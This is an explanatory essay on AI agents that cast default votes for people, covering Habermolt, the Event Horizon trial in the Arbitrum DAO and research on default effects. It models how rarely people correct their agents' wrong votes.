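# Default effects and human override of votes cast by AI agents

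## How an AI agent votes by default and what an override requires

A voting agent is an AI system with authority to cast votes for one person. It predicts how that person would vote on a question and casts the prediction as a default vote, which counts unless the person steps in. Writers have proposed such agents for legislation, ballot initiatives and online organisations, and at least one live trial, Event Horizon, uses them. The usual safeguard is a right to override any default vote, which protects people only if they use it when the agent predicts their vote incorrectly.

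### Two schemes

César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, brought the idea to a wide audience in a 2018 TED talk on what he called augmented democracy. He began with the poor record of plain online voting. Madrid let its residents vote on how to spend about 30 million euros, but only a few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes because people lacked the time and attention to take part.

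*Augmented Democracy*, Hidalgo's answers to questions about the talk, describes a "digital twin" that would make up the shortfall. The twin predicts how its user would vote on a bill before parliament, based on the bill's content and data the user volunteers, such as survey answers or reading habits. The user chooses the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace and can switch algorithms at any time, withdraw the data, and correct wrong predictions. Hidalgo wanted only unofficial experiments with no bearing on policy. In such experiments, a wrong prediction does no harm, and correcting it gives the twin more training data. If the votes were binding, the user would have to correct a wrong prediction before the voting deadline, which is much harder. Hidalgo left several questions for the experiments to settle, including how often the system should contact its users and whether their stated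 preferences should expire.

In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, extended the idea to binding votes by proposing that personal agents vote for their owners in DAOs. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a body whose members use blockchain tokens to vote on its rules and how to spend its funds. The agents would consult their owners on some questions before voting and decide the rest alone.

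### The life of a default vote

Suppose Ana belongs to a DAO that is voting this week on whether to spend part of its fund on advertising. Long before the proposal, she authorised her agent to vote for her and told it something about herself. The agent compares the proposal with the information it has on Ana, predicts that she would vote yes, and notifies her. She can then change the vote during an objection period. If she doesn't, the agent votes yes, and the result stands after the poll closes.

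Real systems rearrange these stages. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where agents deliberate for absent users. The agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the answers. It periodically looks through the open deliberations, joins those for which it rates that memory as sufficient, writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks candidate statements. The rankings work as ballots, since the platform feeds them into a voting rule that picks one winning statement. The user learns of this only afterwards, through a weekly email. Each email presents the one recent action that a language model scored as most likely to misrepresent the user, with a link to a page for editing or withdrawing it.

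On Habermolt, it is tolerable for an agent to vote first and notify its user later, because deliberations have no automatic end and the platform recalculates the result whenever a user changes something. Ana's DAO poll, however, closes on Friday. If her notice arrives in a weekly email on Saturday, she can improve her agent's next vote but can't change this one. Low and colleagues found a version of this problem even on Habermolt. Correcting an agent's memory changes only its future contributions, so the user still has to find and fix each earlier one with the same mistake by hand, and a busier agent leaves more of them to fix.

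An override changes one vote, and people easily confuse it with revocation or a veto. Revocation ends the agent's authority to cast future votes but doesn't replace them with Ana's own choices, so she has no vote unless she casts one herself. A veto stops a whole decision that would otherwise take effect, and it belongs to a body or to many people acting together. If Ana overrides her agent's yes with a no, the DAO may still buy the advertising.

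It also matters whether people get an agent only if they ask for one (opt-in) or have one unless they refuse it (opt-out). Hidalgo's voluntary experiments were opt-in. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes assigning every citizen an agent as a political delegate, to vote on each piece of legislation. If a state did this without asking first but let people leave, enrolment would be opt-out, and a citizen who never opened the letter about the scheme would still have an agent that voted. Unlike someone who had opted in, that citizen would have made no decision about the arrangement.

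### The four steps of an override

Suppose Ana's agent votes yes by default, but she would have chosen no if she had looked at the question. The yes is a wrong vote, meaning a default vote that differs from what the person would have chosen after looking at the question. Four things have to happen for Ana's no to count.

She has to see the notice. She has to spot the mismatch, which takes some grasp of the proposal, because "your agent voted yes on proposal 214" looks perfectly fine to someone who has no idea what proposal 214 is. She has to keep her own view when the agent, perhaps with a fluent paragraph of reasons, has come down on the other side. And she has to act in time. The correction rate, meaning the share of wrong votes that people change, is the product of the four probabilities:

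correction rate = P(sees the notice) × P(spots the mismatch) × P(keeps own view) × P(acts in time)

Each probability is conditional on the step before, so P(spots the mismatch) is the chance that someone who has seen the notice of a wrong vote recognises it as wrong. This matters when the probabilities come from separate experiments. People who open notices are probably more interested in the vote than people who ignore them, and so better at spotting errors. A detection rate from a random sample of the public would then be too low, and one from a laboratory, where the experimenter shows everybody the screen, may be too high.

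A vote counts as wrong if it differs from what Ana would have chosen by looking at the question herself. If the agent's reasons persuade her, the formula therefore treats that as a failure to keep her own view, even if the reasons were good. This is sometimes harsh, but the alternative is worse, because if agreement after the fact made a vote right, an agent could reduce its error rate by being persuasive.

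Even moderate rates at each step can leave few wrong votes corrected. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of people see the notice, half of those spot the mismatch, 70% of those keep their view and 60% of those act in time. Then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.084, so if 10 votes in every 100 are wrong, people correct fewer than one of them.

The correction rate can never exceed the lowest of the four probabilities, and improving one step has a limited effect. If everyone saw the notice, the correction rate in the example would rise from 8.4% to 21%. If everyone instead kept their own view, it would rise to 12%. Even with a 90% probability at each step, about a third of wrong votes would remain uncorrected.

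### Why a low override rate proves little

The correction rate is hard to observe, because nobody knows which votes were wrong without finding out what people would have chosen. Operators can easily count something else, the override rate, which is the share of all default votes that people change. It is tempting to read a low override rate as satisfaction. Two invented cases show the trouble, on the assumption that people change only wrong votes:

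| | Wrong votes per 100 | Correction rate | Overrides per 100 votes | Wrong votes left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate agent, attentive person | 1 | 84% | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Poor agent, inattentive person | 10 | 8.4% | 0.84 | 9.16 |

The operator's dashboard would show the same override rate for both. In practice the rate is even harder to interpret, because people also change votes that were right when the agent cast them, after having second thoughts or misreading the notice.

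The number of wrong votes a real agent would cast is uncertain, but early tests give no reason to assume it would be small. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports a study by Hidalgo and others of 267 volunteers in Brazil, who chose between pairs of policies from the 2022 presidential candidates' programmes. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then used them to predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political leaning. The models were right about 70 to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. An agent that voted with the same accuracy would cast about 23 to 30 wrong votes in 100.

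A working agent should do better than those models, which date from 2024 or before and had only demographic facts about the people whose choices they predicted, with no interviews or voting histories. The figure is therefore a pessimistic estimate. The uneven errors may be harder to fix. All six models predicted the choices of liberals better than those of conservatives and centrists, and the choices of graduates better than those of non-graduates. With an override right, the people whose choices the software predicts least accurately have the most votes to correct.

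The rate at which Habermolt users revise their agents' opinions is ambiguous. Of 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the platform, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the platform's own data suggest that at least some of the other 83 had something to correct. Opinions that agents wrote unprompted resembled one another more than opinions that followed an interview on the topic (an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match), and in one deliberation 36 of 54 unprompted opinions opened with the same phrase. Some of these opinions seem to reflect the language model's habits rather than the users' views. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people can sincerely hold similar opinions, so this evidence only hints at hidden errors and doesn't show how many there are. The revisions are also hard to interpret because,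 as Low and colleagues point out, the platform cannot distinguish users who are fixing the agent's mistake from users who have changed their minds.

### What the right to override is for

Whether a rarely used override right is a problem depends partly on its purpose, which could be to correct errors. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders describe a system built on this idea in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. The AI proxy consults its owner on a ballot question only when the owner's record doesn't make their position clear. It can also guess the owner's answer and check the guess with them, so that the software learns how often it needs to ask and the owner learns how far to trust it. Each owner could set how often the proxy asks, depending on how much error they will tolerate.

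On this view, few overrides are fine as long as few votes are wrong. Someone who cares only about the collective result could accept more wrong votes, because individual errors in different directions cancel out. Gudiño-Rosero found that combining a small sample of volunteers with a model's predictions gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone, even though the models often got individual choices wrong. But errors don't cancel out if they lean one way, and the gaps between liberals and conservatives are a reason to worry that they might.

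The other answer is that the right keeps the vote the person's own decision. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that people who cast votes determine for themselves how their preferences count, and that a system that infers preferences through a process hardly anyone can interpret doesn't guarantee this. Schneier and Sanders are interested in proxies but share some of this concern. Their AI Frontiers essay draws on Aristotle's idea that people form political preferences by learning, discussing and arguing, rather than already having them for software to find. If this is right, Ana would lose the occasion to make up her mind even if an agent predicted her vote perfectly.

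Lavi would disagree. In *One Person, One Bot*, the owner controls the agent continuously, deciding how much freedom it has and when to step in, and the arrangement counts as a return to direct democracy. On this view, the owner is the author of the agent's votes because the owner controls it, much as an employer remains responsible for letters that an assistant drafts and sends. The defence has some force against the current system, in which citizens hand nearly all legislative votes to representatives and cannot take any back. But a representative's vote is publicly the representative's own, while Ana's default vote is counted as hers. If she has not looked at a question in three years, it is hard to say what control she has beyond being able to log in.

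Gudiño-Rosero warns of political deskilling, in which people who trust their agents to vote as they would may stop trying to understand what they are voting on. They then lose authorship of their votes and are less likely to notice when the agent votes differently from how they would, so people may become worse at checking an agent after years of trusting it. A high override rate would not prove authorship, and a low one would not rule it out. Someone who reads every proposal and agrees with the agent each time has authored every vote without overriding any. A better measure of authorship is how many of the default votes the person looked at.

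## Why people leave a default in place

People often leave a default in place for reasons unrelated to whether it suits them. A default effect is the increase in the number of people who end up with an option when it becomes what they get by doing nothing. Economists have measured it mostly in pension saving, where many employees stay at whatever rate their employer first set. They usually give three explanations. Changing a default takes effort, which people put off. People may also take the default as advice from whoever set it, or feel that it is already theirs, so changing it feels like a loss.

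If effort keeps people from overriding a voting agent, a clearer summary of each proposal should produce more overrides. If they instead take the default as advice, a persuasive summary from the agent could produce fewer.

### An experiment that separates the causes

In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) tested these explanations on 949 employees of Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. The company gave each employee a savings account funded from their salary. By lottery, it started half of them at 5% of their pay and the other half at zero, and anyone could change the rate by calling, texting or emailing human resources. The company also used the lottery to set whether it would add nothing, 25% or 50% to what each employee saved. After two months, employees who had started at 5% were 40 percentage points more likely to be saving than those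 who had started at zero. Adding 50% to people's savings had about the same effect.

Advice is an unlikely cause here. The company had told employees that a lottery set their starting rate, so they had little reason to think anyone was recommending it. But Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, compared earlier studies and found larger effects where people could take the default as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs. A voting agent's default is a prediction of what the person wants, which makes it much more like a recommendation than a lottery result is. Advice would therefore add to whatever effect the other causes produce.

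The effort of contacting human resources doesn't explain much either, since employees only had to send a text message. Forgetting doesn't explain much, because when the researchers texted employees their current rate and the number to call, only 6 of 224 changed it that day or the next. A telephone consultation, in which an adviser offered to calculate how much the employee would save at different rates, had more effect. Of 469 employees randomly chosen to receive the offer, 54 changed their rate, and 47 of those had asked for the calculations. People who asked may have been readier to change anyway, so the calculations may have caused fewer than 47 of the changes. Still, a much larger share of employees changed their rate after the offer than after the reminder, which suggests that people keep a default partly because working out what they want takes effort. Even so, almost nine in ten employees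 offered the consultation kept their existing rate.

The experiment is less conclusive about ownership. If employees had regarded their full salary as theirs and savings as a loss, those who started at 5% with no company contribution should have stopped saving. But 36% of them stayed at exactly 5%. Blumenstock and his co-authors could not rule out that people quickly came to treat whichever rate they were given as their own. A default vote might produce the same feeling, especially if the screen shows "your vote: yes".

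Ana's agent has voted yes to the advertising. A one-tap override button would save her only the small effort of changing the vote. She would still have to understand the proposal well enough to have a view.

### When an override is worth the effort

Even someone with no bias at all may sensibly leave a wrong vote in place. Political scientists have long described the decision to vote as a comparison of costs and benefits, and the same comparison works for an override. Ana should act if

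q·B + D > c

where q is the chance that changing her vote changes the result, B is the benefit to her of that change, D is the satisfaction of voting her own way and c is the effort, all but q measured in money.

Suppose Ana's DAO has 401 members with one vote each, and each of the other 400 is equally likely to vote yes or no. The chance that they split 200 to 200, leaving her vote to decide, is about 4%. Stopping the advertising is worth €50 to her, and voting her own way is worth €1. Reading the proposal takes 20 minutes, which she values at €4. The expected benefit is 0.04 × €50 + €1 = €3, which is less than €4, so she leaves the vote alone.

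The 4% chance of a tie is close to the highest Ana can hope for. If each of the others has a 55% chance of voting yes, it falls to about 0.5%, and q·B falls from €2 to 27 cents. With 40,000 other voters and the same lean, both are practically zero, and only D can justify the effort. In smaller votes, the effort may still be worthwhile if Ana cares about other people. If stopping the advertising is worth €50 to each of the 401 members and she counts all of it, B is about €20,000, and even a 0.5% chance of deciding the result is worth over €100. But she would need to be confident that her choice is better for everybody, which is difficult when she hasn't read the proposal.

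The inequality also assumes that Ana already knows the vote is wrong. In fact she finds out only by looking, which is most of the cost. If w is the chance that a default vote is wrong, looking is worthwhile when

w × (q·B + D) > c

If w is 25%, about the error rate of the models tested in Brazil, looking is worth 75 cents to her instead of €3. If a summary cut her reading time to five minutes, worth €1, she would have reason to read it if she knew the vote was wrong, but not if she had to find out. If the agent is wrong once in 100 votes, looking is worth 3 cents. The more accurate the agent, the less reason its owner has to check any particular vote, so its remaining errors are likely to stand.

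This matters most when the agents' errors favor the same side. Suppose the agents of 30 members who would have voted no all vote yes because the software misreads people like them. These errors move the margin by 60 votes, enough to change a close result. Yet each of the 30 owners still faces a small q and has good reason not to check, and an override right relies on each of them to correct the shared error individually.

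### Putting it off until the poll closes

Present bias, the tendency to weigh immediate costs and rewards more heavily than later ones, can stop people from overriding even when, by the inequality, they should. In the model Blumenstock and colleagues use, a person values acting today at βv − c and acting later at βv − βc. Here v is the reward, which always arrives later, c is the effort, and β is below 1 for someone with present bias.

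On a question that matters more to Ana, the reward v (her q·B + D) is €5, while the effort is still €4. She knows the vote is wrong, and without present bias she would act, for a gain of €1. With β at 0.7, acting today is worth 3.50 − 4 = −€0.50, but acting tomorrow looks worth 3.50 − 2.80 = €0.70, so she decides to wait. The values are the same the next day, and she keeps putting it off until Friday, when the poll closes. She can no longer delay then, but acting is still worth −€0.50, so she lets the yes stand.

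A saver who behaves like this loses a month's saving each time but can still start the next month. In a vote with a deadline, someone who keeps postponing ends up accepting the agent's choice. The deadline does help people who care a bit more. If v were €6, Ana would still postpone until Friday, when acting would be worth 4.20 − 4 = €0.20, and she would do it. With no deadline, she might have kept postponing. But because she waits until the last day, a long meeting or a flat battery could prevent her from overriding the vote.

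One Roshan employee told the researchers he had meant to change his rate in each of the previous six months but never found time to think through the effect on his budget. Employees with little present bias, at the 90th percentile of β, were about 9 percentage points less likely to stay at the default than those at the 10th percentile, but the measure explained less than 1% of the variation in who stayed. Present bias probably contributes, but these data can't show that it is the main cause.

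One remedy is to have no default and make people choose. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a company that required new employees to state within 30 days whether they wanted to join its savings plan. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to opt in. Their analysis favours requiring a choice when people procrastinate and want very different things, and setting a default when people know too little to choose well.

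The Afghan experiment also ended with an active choice. Of the 161 employees who had started at zero with no company contribution, only one had opted in during the first two paydays. When the researchers later made everyone answer yes or no, 34% of this group chose to save. Not opting in had therefore been a poor guide to what they would choose when asked, although six months of hearing about the scheme may also have changed some minds. Of those who had started at 5% with no company contribution, about 50% chose to save, so the old default still affected people after it was removed.

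For votes, active choice would mean asking Ana and recording an abstention if she didn't answer. No agent could then cast a wrong vote for her, but people who are short of time would drop out, as most residents did in Madrid's online budget vote. Under the conditions Carroll and colleagues identified, people's wide disagreement about politics favours asking them, but they often know little about a particular proposal, which favours a default. Tailoring the default to each person weakens the argument from disagreement, but only to the extent that the agent's predictions are accurate.

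### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for a change that leaves every option open. According to Columbia Business School, where the work was done, this means that people choosing between two options pick the preselected one 27 percent more on average.

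*The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) points out that almost all the variation between the studies behind this average (98%) reflects real differences rather than chance, and that many of the studies found no effect or a negative one. The paper's own experiments suggest one reason. Defaults in favour of an action had an advantage when people had to decide quickly, but a trivial advantage or none when they took longer. Even if a poll stays open for a week, someone who opens the notice on a bus and spends eight seconds on it has made a quick decision.

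Researchers also disagree about whether published studies exaggerate the effects of nudges. Nudges are changes to how a choice is presented, and they include reminders and reworded letters as well as defaults. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared trials in academic journals with all the trials run by two large American units that test nudges for governments. The journal trials raised uptake by 8.7 percentage points on average and the units' trials by 1.4. DellaVigna and Linos attributed most of the gap to journals preferring striking results. Maier and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed a large collection of published studies and lowered the estimated average effect from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04.

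These are good reasons to distrust the 0.68, but much weaker reasons to think that defaults do nothing, because the government trials mostly tested letters and messages, and the reanalysis averaged over many kinds of nudge whose effects differed widely. Large field experiments that measure what people did, such as the Afghan study and an electricity trial in Sacramento, are better evidence.

The Sacramento utility placed some randomly chosen households on one of two plans that charged more at peak times, and invited others to volunteer. Only 4% of the households placed on one plan left it, and 2.1% left the other, according to J-PAL's *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*. *Default Effects and Follow-On Behaviour* (Fowlie et al., 2021) estimates that over 70% of households would stay on a plan if enrolled but would not have volunteered for it. These households still used less electricity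 when the price rose. RMI, an energy research organisation, reports that each household enrolled by default responded less than a volunteer did, but there were so many more of them that the utility expected default enrolment in one plan to save three times as much power as voluntary enrolment.

People who stayed on a plan didn't always approve of it. In a survey presented by the utility and published by the Environmental Defense Fund, three quarters of the volunteers but only about half of the households enrolled by default said they would like to stay on their plan. Some of the others may have had no opinion. Either way, a 4% exit rate would have been a poor measure of how many people wanted the plan.

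People who ask for a voting agent, as in Hidalgo's experiments, would probably resemble the volunteers. If a state assigned every citizen an agent, as Lavi proposes, most owners might resemble the passive households and give their agents less attention. They would also lack a prompt like the households' electricity bills, which showed when electricity was expensive, because they would not notice any harm to themselves from a wrong vote.

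Default effects can fade with time. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, compared about 118,000 employees hired in the year before or after nine American firms introduced automatic saving. The usual method of projecting early behaviour forward suggested that saving would rise by 2.6% of income. When they accounted for what employees did over several years, the estimate fell to 0.6%, partly because some workers left before they were entitled to all of their employer's contributions and many withdrew their savings when they changed jobs. Those two causes have no counterpart in voting, but two others are relevant.

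The effect of a savings default shrinks over time partly because people without the default catch up. Among workers hired before automatic enrolment in a study reproduced in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, participation rose from about 25% in the first month to 80% by the twentieth. Voters can't catch up in this way because their poll closes. The large effects seen in the first months of a savings plan are therefore a better guide to a default vote than the small effects seen after years.

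The other cause is more encouraging for overrides, because people do reject repeated defaults, at least when each one visibly reduces their pay. In 21 firms that raised employees' saving rates automatically, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. About 60% accepted in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. Choi and colleagues suggest that employees in their sample of 21 firms may have noticed the increases more.

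### The union political levy

The closest political case comes from Britain, where a trade union that wants to spend money on party politics must keep a separate political fund, which members pay into through a small levy. Contributors in Northern Ireland paid less than £6 each on average in 2014, judging from the totals in *Written evidence (TUP0006)*, submitted to Parliament by TULO, the body that coordinates Labour-affiliated unions.

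Parliament has changed the default four times. Under a 1913 law, union members paid into their union's political fund unless they opted out. A 1927 law required them to opt in, and in 1946 a Labour government restored the opt-out. The Trade Union Act 2016 brought back opting in for people who joined from March 2018. The Employment Rights Act 2025 restored the opt-out for people joining from 18 February 2026, according to the *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) of the Certification Officer, who regulates unions.

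| Year | Rule | Share of members paying, in unions with a political fund |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | Opt-out, replaced by opt-in | 75% |
| 1939 | Opt-in | 50% |
| 1944 | Opt-in | 43% |
| End of 1945 | Opt-in | 45% |
| End of 1947 | Opt-out | 91% |
| 2016 | Opt-out | 86% |

The first three figures are calculated from numbers the Minister of Labour gave Parliament, printed in Hansard's *Registered trade unions political funds*. The 1945 and 1947 figures count members liable to pay and come from a Treasury answer in Hansard for 3 February 1949. For 2016, about 4.65 million members contributed and 790,000 did not, according to returns published by the Certification Officer.

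The doubling between 1945 and 1947 is the most informative change, because it happened too fast for a slow shift in opinion to explain. For almost half of the members, the rule seems to have determined whether they paid. The long decline after 1927 is harder to interpret, because union membership grew by millions in those years and the new members may have been less political.

Northern Ireland kept the opt-in rule after 1946, and in 2014 27.8% of members there contributed, compared with more than 85% in Great Britain. TULO was campaigning against the 2016 law and so had an interest in showing that the rule matters, but it concedes that political culture and party organisation in Northern Ireland also differ. Contribution rates in Northern Ireland ranged from 0.7% in one union to 73.2% in another under the same rule, so the default is not the only influence.

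Inertia may not be the only reason union members kept paying under opt-out. Hansard's *Political levy* records an MP asking the government whether trade unionists kept paying because they feared shop stewards, and the minister replying that there was no reliable information on their reasons. The ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, lists both inertia and possible fear of opting out. It could be just as hard to tell why people leave an AI agent's default vote in place if colleagues or fellow members can see who has overridden an agent.

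The 2018 change affected only new members, so a national total mixes people who joined under different rules. The government's guidance on the latest reversal, *Trade union law*, covers members who had joined since 2018 and never opted in. It keeps them out of the levy and treats them as having given notice to opt out, whether they made a decision or did nothing. This protects people from a charge they never agreed to, but it also records silence as a choice, as a default vote does.

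Unlike a default vote, the levy is a standing instruction that applies to later cases until someone changes it. ExxonMobil's programme for voting small shareholders' shares with its board works in much the same way. Under opt-out, members had years to leave, yet participation remained high. Someone with a week to override a vote has less time, but a particular proposal may interest them more than a general contribution to politics.

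### When defaults fail

Strong preferences weaken a default. In Afghanistan, enrolling employees in a savings plan by default raised participation by 47 percentage points among those offered no company contribution, but by 29 points among those offered a 50% contribution. People have preferences at least as strong about some votes. Someone who has campaigned against abortion for years is unlikely to let an agent's vote in favor of it stand once they have seen that vote. Few people feel as strongly about a grants budget or a change to a committee's rules. Even a clear gain doesn't always lead people to change a default, as 39% of the Afghan employees who were saving nothing by default and could have had the 50% contribution didn't claim it.

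Distrust should weaken a default by making people less likely to take it as advice, but they still have to work out what to do instead. In Afghanistan, the default effect was large even though trust in financial institutions was low. The employees may have trusted their employer more than a bank, however. People who choose a voting agent presumably trust it to some extent. Distrust would be more common if the state assigned the agents, but the owners would then also include the people least interested in checking the votes.

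Making it easy to opt out helps least when nothing else is done. The official guidance *Trade union political funds* says that a union's application form must tell new members that they can opt out without suffering for it. Roshan's employees could change their saving rate with a text message, but about half never did. A voting app can make an override just as easy to submit, but it is much harder to simplify the decision itself, because Ana still has to find out what the advertising would cost and what else the money could pay for, and then decide which she prefers. The agent could do that work for her, but she would then be relying on it again.

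## How often people override AI agents and delegates in online voting

An override rate would show whether people use their right to override at all, though it proves little by itself. Event Horizon gave AI agents real votes in 2025 but published almost nothing about overrides. Better records exist for several older systems that let people replace a vote that a human delegate would otherwise cast for them. Most of the figures in them count people who vote for themselves or switch delegates, which is not quite the same as correcting a wrong vote.

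### The Event Horizon trial

Arbitrum is a network built on Ethereum. Holders of its token, ARB, vote in the Arbitrum DAO with one vote per token, so someone with a few hundred dollars' worth has almost no influence. In September 2024 the DAO lent the voting power of 7 million ARB from its treasury to a public pool for one year. Event Horizon, the team that ran the pool, let people join for free and gave each member one vote on how the pool should vote. The pool then cast all 7 million votes for whichever option won. According to L2BEAT, a research group that votes in the DAO, the pool became the DAO's 19th largest delegate.

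Under the terms in Event Horizon's *Delegate to a public access, public good citizen enfranchisement pool*, an oversight body called the MSS kept the tokens. It could make the pool abstain or, if the DAO asked, withdraw the pool's voting power. The DAO therefore had a veto over the pool's vote before any AI agents were involved.

Event Horizon (2024) reported only about 18 voters per proposal that December, although people held 610 voting passes. A critic in the forum thread *Event Horizon Updates* later counted an average of 16 voters, many of them already delegates in the DAO, and recalled that the team had predicted more than 2,600. Lack of influence can't explain the low turnout, because 16 voters sharing 7 million ARB each had a say over more than 400,000 tokens on average.

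The team concluded that voting was too much work, since it meant following forum arguments, joining calls and voting on the same proposal twice. The critic thought most people weren't interested. Under either explanation, overrides should be rare, because whatever kept people from voting would also keep them from checking an agent's vote.

In 2025 Event Horizon gave voters AI agents. A new user answered a few questions, which took under two minutes, and the agent then voted on each proposal. The team soon had agents read the forum discussion before voting. Event Horizon reported that turnout in its voting pool rose from 10–15 voters per proposal to about 150 within two weeks. But it also expected agents to keep voting "in perpetuity", so a user who forgot about their agent after a week would still count toward turnout on every proposal.

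### Overriding an agent in the pool

Event Horizon users could preview how their agent would vote and read its reasons in a history tab. To vote differently, they had to tell the agent in a chat how to vote on that proposal. Event Horizon had phased out voting by button after someone manipulated the pool with multiple accounts. Sending every vote through an agent let the team block suspicious votes, and the team could read all the chats. A person's own vote therefore counted only if the agent followed the instruction and the operator hadn't frozen it.

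The team also advertised that the agents could complete a vote in minutes. If the pool had ever worked that fast, users would have had only minutes to see the preview and object.

Because the pool voted as one block, people had little reason to override. When it voted on a proposal to cut its own power, 189 of 218 votes went to the same option, so Ana could have changed her vote without moving a single token. Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*, a later plan, suggested splitting the pool's power in proportion to its members' votes. Under that system, each override in the earlier poll would have moved about 32,000 of the 7 million tokens.

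An override could change the DAO's decision only if it changed the pool's vote and the pool's vote changed the result. Event Horizon offered to have the pool abstain on contentious proposals that it was likely to decide, which would have made the second condition almost impossible to meet. Abstaining would have protected the DAO from the agents' mistakes, but it would also have made overrides useless in the votes where they could matter most.

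### What the operator published about overrides

Event Horizon's mid-programme report gave no override rate. The closest evidence is in the team's summary of a vote on a grant programme, in which the pool cast 79 votes in favour and 17 against. The team attributed "a handful" of the 17 to "forced votes" made on external instruction. If the instructions came from the agents' owners, and a handful means about five, these votes made up about 5% of the 96 cast.

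That is a weak basis for an estimate. The team didn't define a forced vote or say whether any of the 79 votes in favour were forced. An owner might also have told the agent to vote no when it would have done so anyway. With access to every chat, the team could have counted how many votes followed an owner's instruction and compared those instructions with the previews.

Event Horizon proposed to infer satisfaction from continued use, reasoning that people who let an agent keep voting are presumably happy with how it represents them. But an agent also keeps voting after its user loses interest, so continued use could be as misleading as the low exit rate in the Sacramento electricity trial. Event Horizon regarded the permanent votes as a defence, because an attacker with fake accounts would have to outnumber them. The Internet Computer, another blockchain, instead asks voters to reconfirm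 their delegates every six months.

The team also had the better idea of asking people after a vote whether the agent had represented them. This would help estimate how many votes were wrong, including those nobody had noticed. The mid-programme report contained no results from such a check.

Event Horizon's case for the agents depended heavily on their accuracy. It argued that 1,000 agents voting with 95% accuracy would represent people better than 10 people voting for themselves. The 95% figure was hypothetical. It also expected people to need the override less as the agents improved. Even at 95% accuracy, however, 50 of the 1,000 agents would vote wrongly on each proposal, and most of those errors might favour the same side.

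The team's results from Scroll, another DAO where it ran a pool, give some reason for concern that agents could share an error. In one vote there before agents were introduced, 55 of 59 voters were in favour. Once agents were voting, Event Horizon reported 127 of 130 in favour of a constitution and 160 of 161 in favour of a technical upgrade. These figures don't show that the agents made a shared error, because the three votes were on different questions and people also vote almost unanimously for popular proposals. But if the agents did make one, dozens of owners would have had to notice it separately to change the pool's vote. The agents disagreed more in Arbitrum, where 17 votes went against the grant programme.

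### How the Arbitrum DAO responded

Many delegates objected that the DAO had lent its voting power to bring more people into governance and had never approved a trial of AI agents. In the forum thread *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, the delegate group SEEDGov compared the 187 active agents with the about 18 people who had voted in December and asked who controlled the agents. Another delegate team, which had a member voting in the pool, noted that the pool had cast 212 votes on a recent proposal. The team couldn't tell how many came from people instructing their agents and how many from agents acting alone.

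L2BEAT, which had supported the original loan, proposed a vote on whether the DAO should leave the 7 million ARB in place, cut it to 100,000, or take it all back. L2BEAT thought 100,000 would keep the pool among the meaningful delegates without letting it swing a result. The vote was due to run from 29 May to 5 June 2025.

The 100,000 option won, and the MSS began returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury. Event Horizon had supported the cut, as had its pool, which cast 189 votes for 100,000, 25 for no change and 3 for taking everything back, with 1 abstention. Nobody outside the company could say how many of those 189 votes a person had decided. The DAO responded to its doubts about the agents by limiting the damage they could do, rather than relying on their owners to correct them.

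The number of votes kept rising after the pool lost almost all its borrowed power. Goverland's *AGV* (2025), a page from a service that tracks DAO votes, lists 385 votes from the pool in a council election that ended in December 2025. Goverland also lists 378 for a proposal that October. When only people could vote, the pool attracted no more than about 18 voters, even with hundreds of thousands of tokens each. New users may have joined for the agents, but part of the growth is what we would expect if agents keep voting whether or not their owners are paying attention.

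Optimism, another network built on Ethereum, has also tried AI delegates and selected several teams to build them. In the forum discussion of Event Horizon's later plan, a member of one of those teams recommended letting several developers compete, as Optimism had. Someone in the discussion also suggested judging AI delegates by the same criteria as human ones, namely participation, contribution and alignment with the DAO's mission. An AI delegate could do well on all three and still cast votes that the people it represented would have rejected.

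### Inherited votes on the Cosmos Hub

The Cosmos Hub, a separate blockchain, has for years let human delegates cast default votes that token holders can override. Holders of its token, ATOM, can earn rewards by staking it with a validator, an operator that helps run the network. Under the rules in Cosmos' *Concepts*, these holders inherit their validator's vote unless they vote directly.

Suppose a validator has 100 tokens of its own, holds another 9,900 for other people, and votes yes. If none of those people vote, the tally is 10,000 for yes. If people with 900 of the 9,900 tokens vote no themselves, the tally is 9,100 for yes and 900 for no. The result is the same whether they vote before or after the validator, as long as the poll is open.

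The voting period on Cosmos was initially two weeks. The Cosmos documentation acknowledges that an urgent proposal might pass before holders could react to their validator's vote, but says this isn't a problem because passing early takes more than two thirds of all voting power. That rule stops a small group of validators from rushing a proposal through. It protects individual holders less, because votes inherited from validators can count toward the two thirds.

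The most detailed figures on direct voting come from Proposal 82, a bitterly contested plan in 2022 to change the Hub's role and the supply of ATOM. More than a third of the voting power went to "no with veto", enough to block it. Hess, a blockchain analyst, counted 58,300 accounts that voted, of which only 156 belonged to validators. Tens of thousands of holders can therefore vote directly when a dispute is prominent enough.

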